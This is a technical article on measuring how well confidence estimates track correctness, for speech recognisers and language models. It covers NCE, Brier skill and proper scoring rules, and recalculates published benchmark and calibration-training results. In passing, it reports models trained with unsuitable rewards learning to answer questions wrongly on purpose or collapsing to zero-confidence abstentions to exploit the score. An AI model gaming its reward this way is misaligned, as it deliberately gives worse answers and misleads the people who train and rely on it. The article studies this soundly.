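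A fixed 50% baseline suits a forecasting site whose questions could be worded either way. "Will the bill pass?" and "Will the bill fail?" are the same question with the labels reversed, so the share of questions that resolve as yes depends partly on phrasing. Correctness labels always have the same meaning, so the share of correct predictions is a property of the system on that data. For confidence estimates, the counterpart of the Peer score is the difference in log loss between two estimators on the same predictions, which needs no chance level.

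## Can scores be compared between systems of different accuracy?

NCE scores can be compared between systems of different accuracy only with care, because each system's confidences are scored on its own predictions. Two recognisers transcribing the same recording output different words and make different errors, so their confidence estimates are scored against different lists of correctness labels, and one list may be easier to predict than the other.

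Gillick and colleagues warned at the end of their 1997 paper that the error rate and the quality of the confidences "cannot easily be separated" in their score. For that reason, they had not tried to compare confidences between collections of speech, or between recognisers on the same speech, and they left the problem for later work. A year later, Vaver used Spanish telephone conversations to study how NCE varies with a recogniser's performance.

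Dividing by the baseline entropy helps, but it doesn't make the scores of two systems comparable.

### One warning signal at four accuracies

Suppose a system has a warning signal that marks 90% of its correct predictions and 20% of its incorrect ones as safe, and flags the rest. If the system is 80% accurate, then out of 1,000 predictions the signal marks 720 correct and 40 incorrect ones as safe, and flags 80 correct and 160 incorrect ones. The calibrated confidence is therefore 720/760 = 0.947 for the safe group and 80/240 = 0.333 for the flagged group. These confidences give a cross entropy of 0.446 bits, compared with a baseline of 0.722 bits, so the NCE is 0.382.

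The first score column below shows the result of this calculation at other accuracies. The second shows the scores at those accuracies for a signal that flags half of the errors and no correct predictions.

| Average accuracy | NCE, 90% and 20% marked safe | NCE, half of errors flagged, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.397 | 0.311 |
| 80% | 0.382 | 0.373 |
| 95% | 0.312 | 0.414 |
| 99% | 0.239 | 0.438 |

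Each signal's ability to separate right from wrong stays the same at every accuracy, with an ROC area of 0.85 for the first signal and 0.75 for the second. Yet as accuracy rises, the first signal's NCE falls and the second's rises. The first signal has the higher NCE at 50% accuracy, and the second has the higher NCE at 99%.

We can see why by counting bits per error. The baseline entropy is 3.6 bits per error at 80% accuracy and 8.1 at 99%, because rarer errors are more surprising. The first signal saves 1.4 bits per error at 80% accuracy and only 1.9 at 99%. False alarms limit its saving, since more than nine in ten of the predictions it flags at 99% accuracy are correct. The second signal has no false alarms, so a flagged error gets a confidence of 0 and adds nothing to the cross entropy, however rare errors are.

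So no general correction for accuracy can work, because the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the kind of signal. On Gillick and colleagues' data, the recomputed NCE was 0.17 for telephone speech at 66% accuracy and 0.30 for read speech at 88%. We can't tell from these two scores alone whether the study's five clues were more informative on read speech, but the table suggests that they were, since neither signal's score changes nearly that much between those accuracies.

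### A better system with a lower score

Improving a system's predictions can lower its NCE. Suppose the system with the first warning signal answers two-choice questions. At 80% accuracy, its flagged answers are right a third of the time, so the other answer is right two thirds of the time. Switching every flagged answer would raise accuracy from 80% to 88%.

The confidence for the switched answers rises from 0.333 to 0.667. The cross entropy stays at 0.446 bits, because one chance in three and two chances in three are equally uncertain. But the baseline entropy falls from 0.722 to 0.529 bits, so the NCE drops from 0.382 to 0.157. The system has used part of its information about errors to avoid them, and NCE measures only the rest.

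A system that always picks the likelier of two answers also has a ceiling on its score. Its calibrated confidences can't be below 0.5, so the best it can do is to be certain of some answers and guess the rest. At accuracy a, a share 2(1 − a) of the answers must be guesses, and each guess loses 1 bit. The highest possible NCE is therefore

1 − 2(1 − a) / H(a)

which is 0.45 at 80% accuracy and 0.65 at 95%. Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, prove this bound and propose dividing the bits saved by the most that could be saved at that accuracy. In their example, with 70% accuracy, confidences save 0.14 bits. That is 16% of the uncertainty but half of the possible saving.

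Their measure replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence, so it ignores miscalibration. The formula above also doesn't apply to transcription, where a word with a 10% chance of being correct can still be the best candidate.

The two-answer case matters because the answer and the confidence often come from the same information. In *Metacognitive Information Theory*, Dayan (2023) simulated decisions based on noisy evidence. When the confidence was based only on the evidence used for the decision, it removed a larger share of the uncertainty as accuracy rose. We calculate that the NCE in his model is 0.06 at 70% accuracy, 0.14 at 80% and 0.26 at 90%, although the confidences make perfect use of the evidence each time.

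### Adding errors to raise the score

A worse system can also score higher. Suppose a system makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, and 80 are correct. Its NCE is 0. If it then adds 20 obvious errors, such as nonsense words in a transcript that nobody said, each with a confidence of 0.01, its accuracy falls but its NCE rises.

The 20 new errors add only 0.3 bits to the total loss, raising it from 72.2 to 72.5 bits. But accuracy falls to 80 out of 120, or 67%, so the total loss of the constant rises from 72.2 to 110.2 bits. The score is now 1 − 72.5/110.2 = 0.34. An editor has 20 more words to delete, and the confidence scores still don't help find the original 20 errors.

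Weintraub and colleagues introduced normalisation to prevent a version of this problem, in which a recogniser gets an artificially good loss by outputting wrong words and correctly rating them as wrong. Normalisation works if all the words are equally unlikely to be correct. A recogniser that gets 1% of its words right and gives every word a confidence of 0.01 has a loss of only 0.08 bits per word, but its NCE is 0. But normalisation makes the problem worse when obvious errors are mixed with ordinary predictions. In the example, the errors cut the raw loss per prediction by 16%, from 0.722 to 0.604 bits, while the NCE rose from 0 to 0.34.

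### Comparing only the confidence estimators

Scores are easiest to compare when every estimator is scored on the same predictions, because the baseline is then the same. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of getting a confidence for the same answers from one language model, including asking the model and training a separate classifier. The accuracy was therefore 63.0% for all five. A sixth method trained the model to produce answers and confidences together, so its answers were different, and 62.1% of them were correct. This difference in accuracy changes the baseline, the Brier score from always giving the average accuracy as the confidence, by only about 0.002, so it hardly affects the comparison.

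Comparing confidence estimators on a common set of answers helps users choose an estimator for a given system, but it doesn't help them decide which system to buy. An estimator built into one system may be poor at judging another system's answers, and few users need it to judge them.

If the predictions can't be shared, the next best choice is to compare systems of similar accuracy. *System Switch* (2026), a study of when a fast decision model should stop and think, does this for five models with accuracies between 54% and 60%. Their ROC areas ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, and the two most accurate models had the least informative confidences. The study does not make this comparison within a family of models whose accuracies ranged from 29% to 60%.

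Its caution about ROC area is warranted because, in real tasks, an easier question often makes errors easier to recognise as well. The ROC area of our warning signals didn't depend on accuracy only because we constructed them that way. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of how well people's confidence tracks their correctness, using visual and similar tasks at several difficulty levels. ROC area rose by an average of 2.3 standard deviations from the hardest level to the easiest.

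Psychologists try to correct for this by dividing a measure by the value expected from an idealised observer who performs equally well on the task. In Rahnev's tests, such ratios reduced the effect to between 0.1 and 0.4 standard deviations and reversed its direction. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) applies one of these ratios to language models. But the correction assumes that the noise in the evidence has a particular bell-shaped distribution. Meyen and colleagues point out that people answering general-knowledge questions often either know the answer or guess, which doesn't fit that assumption. We expect the same problem when language models answer factual questions.

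### A joint score for answers and confidences

Weintraub and colleagues wanted a single score for comparing recognisers with different error rates. Their joint metric averages the confidences, with a minus sign for incorrect words. It isn't proper, because it rewards pushing every confidence to 0 or 1.

However, a hard threshold that outputs only 0 or 1 can't explain all of the published rise from 0.153 to 0.455. With such a threshold, the metric equals the average accuracy minus the share of words on the wrong side of it. For the test words, that is 0.511 − 0.277 = 0.234. With outputs of −1 and 1, the metric is 1 − 2 × 0.277 = 0.446, which is close to the published figure, so part of the rise probably came from a wider output scale. The objection still stands, because 0.234 is well above 0.153.

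The metric can be repaired. Suppose a score gives f(c) for a correct prediction and g(c) for an incorrect one. Honesty is the best policy only if the expected score is flat at c = p, which requires

p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0

for every p. Weintraub and colleagues' metric has slopes of 1 and −1, so it meets the condition only at p = 0.5. If we keep f(c) = c, the condition forces g′(c) = −c/(1 − c), and therefore g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), apart from a constant. The penalty for an error is then 0.19 at a confidence of 0.5, 1.40 at 0.9 and 3.62 at 0.99. This pair is one of the scores that Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, use to train language models.

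A joint score also has to reward the better answer. Log loss doesn't, even though it is proper, because an answer certain to be wrong loses nothing if given a confidence of 0. Adding 1 point for a correct answer isn't enough. With natural logarithms, a system that honestly reports a probability p of being right then scores p − H(p) on average, which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. If its best answer has a 60% chance of being right, it scores higher by giving one that is certain to be wrong. A bonus of 10 points would limit the problem to answers with less than about one chance in 8,000 of being right, but no finite bonus removes it.

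Damani and colleagues prove that the squared error avoids this problem. If a correct answer earns 1 point and every answer loses its squared error, an honest system earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which always rises with p. Tan and colleagues observed the problem in experiments, where models trained with unsuitable rewards could learn to answer some questions wrongly on purpose.

The next table applies the scores to the example with 20 added errors.

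| Score | 100 predictions | With 20 obvious errors added | Does the score improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCE | 0 | 0.342 | Yes |
| Log loss (bits) | 0.722 | 0.604 | Yes |
| ROC area | 0.50 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Weintraub and colleagues' metric | 0.480 | 0.398 | No |
| Repaired metric | 0.478 | 0.398 | No |
| Correctness minus squared error | 0.640 | 0.533 | No |

All three joint scores get worse, as they should. But they average over the predictions a system outputs, so a recogniser could still score well by transcribing only the few words it is sure of. Dividing by the number of words spoken would prevent that. A joint score also fixes how much a correct answer counts relative to a good confidence estimate, and users may disagree about that weighting.

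### Scoring every possible answer

Another approach is to have each system give a probability to every possible answer, and to score the probability it gave the true one. The systems' log losses are then comparable, because every system is predicting the true answer rather than whether its own prediction is correct.

For a correct prediction with confidence c, the loss is −log₂(c), as before. For an incorrect one, let t be the probability given to the true answer. The loss splits into two parts:

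−log₂(t) = −log₂(1 − c) − log₂(t/(1 − c))

The first part is the ordinary loss of the confidence. The second is the loss from not knowing which of the remaining answers is right. Without it, obvious errors would add almost no loss. Suppose Gupta's ticket software chose one of its eight departments with a confidence of 0.01 and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other seven. If the choice was wrong, the loss would be 0.01 bits when scoring only the confidence, but 2.8 bits when scoring the full distribution.

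When there are only two possible answers, the second part is zero, so the raw log loss of the confidences already compares systems fairly. In the earlier example, switching the flagged answers left the log loss at 0.446 bits, as it should, because switching did not change the system's information about the true answer.

Many systems can't supply the full distribution. Damani and colleagues note that listing and scoring all possible answers is generally impractical for language models that reason at length before answering. The same is true of whole transcripts.

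### Errors among the accepted predictions

Most users want to know how many predictions they can accept without checking, and how many of those will be wrong. Suppose systems A and B answer the same questions. A is 80% accurate and has the first warning signal, while B is 90% accurate and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 90% |
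| Log loss (bits) | 0.446 | 0.469 |
| NCE | 0.382 | 0 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 0.709 | 0.810 |
| Errors if the user accepts everything | 20% | 10% |
| Errors if the user accepts the most confident 76% | 5.3% | 10% |

B is better for someone who has to accept every answer, but A is better for someone who can check at least about 18% of them. A user who tolerates 6% errors could accept about 77% of A's answers but couldn't pick out any set of B's answers that meets the limit. NCE correctly shows that only A's confidences help to find errors, but it isn't enough to decide which system to use.

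The first three rows are worth reporting together, even though accuracy and log loss are enough to calculate NCE, because they show when a high NCE comes with low accuracy. Since obvious errors can lower log loss, it shouldn't be used alone to rank the systems unless the questions have only two possible answers.

Some researchers summarise the errors at all acceptance levels in one number. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) recommends the chance that a prediction is both accepted and wrong, averaged over every share that a user might accept. With accuracy a and ROC area R, this equals

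(1 − R) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

and lower is better. A scores 0.044 and B 0.050, so they are nearly tied when every acceptance level counts equally. The 20 added errors raise the value from 0.100 to 0.111, as they should.

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) instead uses a "prediction rejection ratio", which compares the errors removed by rejecting the least confident predictions with the most that could be removed. The paper presents the ratio as independent of accuracy and so suitable for comparing models with different error rates. But for predictions that are simply right or wrong, the ratio equals 2R − 1, a rescaling of the ROC area R. The 20 obvious errors would raise it from 0 to 0.5.

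## How do language models' confidence estimates compare with their own average accuracy?

How a language model's confidence estimates compare with its average accuracy depends on the model and even more on the task. In one recent benchmark, 12 of 15 commercial models stated confidences that scored better than using their average accuracy as the confidence for every answer. Smaller open models often score worse than this baseline, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

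Papers on language models rarely report NCE, but many report accuracy and Brier score for the same answers. Those two numbers are enough to calculate the Brier skill score, 1 − B/(a(1 − a)), where B is the Brier score and a is the average accuracy. We calculated the skill scores below from published figures, except where the text attributes them to a paper.

Brier scores are easy to misread without the baseline. A model with 60% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.22 has a skill of 1 − 0.22/0.24 = 0.083. A model with 90% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.10 has the better Brier score, but its skill is 1 − 0.10/0.09 = −0.111, which means a constant confidence of 90% would have scored better.

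### Where the confidence comes from

Like a speech recogniser, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest confidence estimate for an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. If the model has to choose from a fixed list of labels, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) divides this product by the sum of the products for all the labels. A label with a product of 0.30 gets a confidence of 0.67 if the other labels' products add up to 0.15.

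Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to write certain words, not how likely its answer is to be right. Damani and colleagues point out that a model that reasons at length has usually reached an answer before writing it down, so the answer's tokens have probabilities near 1 even when the answer is wrong. In their test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, the average token probability had a Brier score of 0.36 at 63% accuracy, a skill of −0.54.

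We can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works even when a provider hides the token probabilities, but the percentage is just more generated text. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the stated percentage predicts whether a model will commit to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes another method, which is to ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree with the most common one as the confidence. If seven of ten answers agree, the confidence is 0.7. The model must generate ten answers instead of one, and the resulting confidence can be too low when several correct answers split the votes, or too high when the model keeps repeating the same error.

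Finally, we can train a separate predictor on answers already marked right or wrong. This predictor can be a second language model that reads the question and the answer, or a probe, which is a small formula applied to the first model's internal activations.

### Fifteen models and a human

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a percentage with every answer. A quarter of the questions were about facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The others tested spatial reasoning, calculation and the recall of single words from well-known texts. A human volunteer answered the same questions once, with internet access and one minute for each.

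| Who answered | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of the constant | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 |
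| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same Brier score, but Claude's confidence estimates had much higher skill, meaning they removed a larger share of the error it would have had by always stating its average accuracy. Gemini got its low Brier score partly by being right more often. The volunteer had a slightly worse Brier score than either model but the highest skill.

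The benchmark's own baseline is a Brier score of 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence. Five models do worse, including Claude Opus 4.1, even though its confidences score better than if it always stated its average accuracy. Random guessing is an awkward standard because any model with an accuracy between 25% and 75% that always states its average accuracy will score worse than 0.1875, despite answering more questions correctly than the guesser.

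These skill scores are rough. Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score had a standard deviation of 0.012 across the three runs, which is about 0.08 in skill, and the runs repeated the same 200 questions, so they don't provide 600 independent ones. The benchmark also counts a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which is a well-calibrated estimate that the model never made. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, so its skill of 0.36 may be partly due to this rule.

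Much of the skill probably comes from recognising the type of question. The volunteer got 92% of the spatial questions right but only 28% of the unknowable ones. Stating the volunteer's accuracy in each category would give a Brier score of 0.157, and against that baseline the volunteer's skill falls from 0.50 to 0.33. (The published category figures average 66%, not 70.5%, so this is approximate.)

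### Stated confidence against a probe

Xi and colleagues compared two confidence estimates for the same answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model that reasons before it answers. One was a percentage that the model stated with each answer. The other came from a probe applied to the model's activations just before the answer began. They asked the model 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets and took ten answers to each question. They had trained the probe on 10,000 other questions from one of those sets, TriviaQA.

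| Questions | Accuracy | Brier score, stated | Skill, stated | Brier score, probe | Skill, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.184 | 0.05 | 0.081 | 0.59 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.455 | −1.20 | 0.097 | 0.51 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.416 | −0.67 | 0.177 | 0.28 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.532 | −6.9 | 0.076 | −0.25 |

(For the baselines we used the paper's own figures, which leave out answers without a usable confidence.)

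Qwen's stated percentages were only slightly better than the average on TriviaQA and far worse on the other sets. A second model, Ministral-3-8B, had negative skill on all four sets with its stated confidences. The probe did much better on the same answers, so Qwen's activations contained information about correctness that was missing from its stated percentages.

The results on SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions, show that a raw Brier score can be misleading. The probe has its lowest Brier score there, 0.076, but a constant estimate of 7% would have done better, scoring about 0.06. On NQ-open, the probe's Brier score is more than twice as high, yet its skill is clearly positive.

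The probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. It ranked a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question only 65% of the time. When Xi and colleagues used it to pick the best of 32 answers to each TriviaQA question, the chosen answer was correct 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote. The probe would therefore help a user decide which questions to look up, but not which of several answers to the same question to believe.

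Recalibrating the stated percentages on TriviaQA raised their skill there from 0.05 to about 0.35. On the other three sets together, the same mapping raised skill from about −1.7 to −0.4, which is still worse than stating each set's average accuracy for every question.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to a reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, a lucky guess receives the same reward as a justified answer, and nothing discourages the model from expressing certainty.

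Damani and colleagues instead use the joint score described earlier, correctness minus squared error, as the reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and an incorrect one loses 0.81. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over users who accept different levels of risk.

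Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, on a version of HotpotQA with some of the evidence missing. They then tested it on standard HotpotQA and on six kinds of question that were not in the training data. The last column gives the skill of the same model after ordinary training, which rewards only correctness.

| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Brier score | Skill with RLCR | Skill with ordinary training |
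|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (familiar) | 1,000 | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.11 | −0.59 |
| TriviaQA | 2,000 | 60.8% | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.62 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 45.4% | 0.25 | −0.01 | −1.57 |
| GPQA (expert-written science) | 448 | 41.5% | 0.27 | −0.11 | −1.51 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1,319 | 86.3% | 0.14 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,220 | 91.3% | 0.17 | −1.14 | −0.08 |
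| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 12.1% | 0.24 | −1.26 | −7.10 |

The paper rounds Brier scores to two decimals, so the 0.11 could be anything from 0.09 to 0.13. This is a real but modest improvement over always stating the average accuracy. Most of the gain over ordinary training comes from avoiding near-certain estimates, which a constant estimate of 62% would also have done.

Among the unfamiliar tasks, skill is clearly positive only on TriviaQA. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR lowered it. The ordinary model's confidence is always between 85% and 100%, close to its 91% accuracy on this test, and RLCR made the model more cautious on questions it could nearly always answer.

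Across the six unfamiliar tasks, the overall skill is −0.23 when each task's own accuracy is the baseline. The paper's averages, a mean accuracy of 56.2% and a mean Brier score of 0.21, give a skill of 0.15 instead. That calculation uses a baseline of 56% for every task, which is far too easy to beat because the accuracies range from 12% to 91%. Using each task's own accuracy lowers the mean baseline Brier score from 0.246 to 0.172.

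A user would struggle to match that second baseline, because it requires knowing the accuracy on each new task in advance. Someone who knew only the HotpotQA result and gave 62% confidence for every answer would have a mean Brier score of 0.250 on the six tasks. RLCR has a skill of 0.15 against this constant (its closeness to the earlier figure is a coincidence). The training is therefore useful when a user has no labelled answers from the new task, but a constant estimated from a few hundred labelled answers would usually do better.

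Training on mathematics gave similar results. The best version was first trained on 500 worked examples of how to look for reasons to doubt a solution. Its skill was 0.28, 0.23 and 0.08 on three familiar sets of mathematics problems. On five unfamiliar sets, it was 0.15 for TriviaQA, about 0 for HotpotQA and negative for the other three. A separate classifier that judged the ordinary model's answers scored 0.25, 0.09 and 0.06 on the familiar sets. A scoring-rule reward therefore isn't the only way to get informative confidences, though the classifier requires a second large model.

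### Choosing the reward

The choice of scoring rule matters more in training than in evaluation, because in training the model can change its answers to suit the rule. Damani and colleagues showed this in a small experiment with log loss, which can reward answers that are certain to be wrong. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw or abstain by answering −1. With squared error in the reward, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly. With log loss, it almost always answered −1 with a confidence of 0. Its Brier score was a perfect 0.00 and its accuracy was 0, which leaves the skill undefined.

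The collapse didn't happen on HotpotQA, where training with log loss gave 59.5% accuracy and a skill of about 0.09. The paper suggests that collapse may depend on the data and the size of the model. The toy task created an unusually strong incentive to collapse because the model was so often unsure.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) tried to reduce the overconfidence that remains on unfamiliar tasks. Their model outputs one confidence estimate in its reasoning and another in its answer. The reward falls by the squared difference between the two estimates when the answer is correct, and by the square of the reasoning estimate when it is incorrect. Each penalty has an adjustable weight.

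These additions make the reward improper. If both weights are 1 and the answer has an 80% chance of being right, we find that the model maximises its expected reward by stating 69% for the answer and 55% for the reasoning. Smaller weights reduce the distortion. Lowering the stated confidence can still help a model that is usually overconfident, and in Lee and Lee's tests the penalty on incorrect answers lowered the Brier score the most. Tan and colleagues offer a cleaner way to get a similar effect. Under their rewards, the model still does best by stating its true confidence, but overstating it reduces the expected reward more than understating it by the same amount.

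The next table uses Lee and Lee's averages over six familiar and six unfamiliar tasks, for models they trained on mathematics. The average of a(1 − a) over several tasks is never higher than its value at the average accuracy, so the skill computed from these averages is an upper limit on the skill measured against each task's own accuracy. Rounding can shift this limit by a few hundredths.

| Model | Training | Highest possible skill, familiar | Highest possible skill, unfamiliar |
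|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | −0.01 | −0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | RLCR | −0.16 | −0.23 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | RL-ARC | −0.10 | −0.02 |

RL-ARC has the better Brier score in every comparison, but only Qwen3-8B could have a clearly positive skill on unfamiliar tasks, at most 0.08. The 0.42 for familiar tasks is probably much too high as well, because those tasks range from school arithmetic to competition problems.

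A scoring rule can also serve as the loss in ordinary fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a form of the Brier score to the probabilities the model assigns to the possible confidence values. Xi and colleagues used this method to train Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA. The skill was 0.48 on new TriviaQA questions. On the other three sets, the mean Brier score was 0.136, which gives an overall skill of about 0.19 if training did not change the accuracy on each set. They got comparable results by teaching the model to state their probe's predictions.

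This is the most encouraging result on unfamiliar questions, although the three sets are fairly similar to TriviaQA, which also consists of short factual questions. Damani and colleagues tested a bigger change, from questions about given paragraphs to mathematics and science. SimpleQA remained a problem. The first version of the probe-taught model had a Brier score of 0.106 on it, which is a skill of roughly −0.6 given an accuracy of about 7%.

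### Forecasts of outside events

When a language model assigns a 70% probability to rain, it is forecasting an event, and the usual baseline is how often such events happen. Using this baseline instead of average accuracy can greatly change the skill score, even though the Brier score stays the same.

Suppose half of the events in a test happen, a model's forecasts are on the right side of 50% in 80% of cases, and its Brier score is 0.15. Always forecasting the event frequency would score 0.25, so the model's skill against that baseline is 0.40. Each forecast can also be treated as a yes-or-no answer with a confidence. A forecast of 30% then becomes "no" with a confidence of 70%, and the squared error doesn't change. But the baseline is now a constant confidence of 80%, which scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the skill is only 0.06. The model's forecasts are much more accurate than the event frequency,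 but its confidence gives little information about which of its answers are wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses the event frequency as the baseline for questions from a prediction market. It also gives 0.15 to 0.20 as the typical Brier score of the best human forecasters, but this range is hard to interpret without the frequency. A Brier score of 0.15 corresponds to a skill score of 0.40 if half of the events happen, but −0.67 if only a tenth do.

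Other work uses the name "Brier skill score" with different baselines. In *FutureSim*, an agent that abstains scores 0. An agent that gave the eventual Super Bowl winner 55% and two other teams 25% and 10% would score 0.725, regardless of how often such forecasts come true.

A good forecast from another source is a harder baseline. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compares language models with a calibrated external forecast on 4,974 questions about events. The external forecast had a Brier score of 0.0757 and the best single language model had 0.0946, a reported skill of −24.9%. Pooling several language models improved the skill to −15.3%. Weighting the language models and the external forecast by their competence on each kind of question raised it to +3.35%, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 4.9%.

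The −24.9% means that the language model did worse than the forecast that was already available, not that it did worse than the event frequency. For yes-or-no events, a constant forecast could match the model's score of 0.0946 only if fewer than about 11% or more than about 89% of the events happened. If 30% of them happened, the model's forecasts would be far better than always forecasting 30%, with a skill of 0.55 against that constant forecast.
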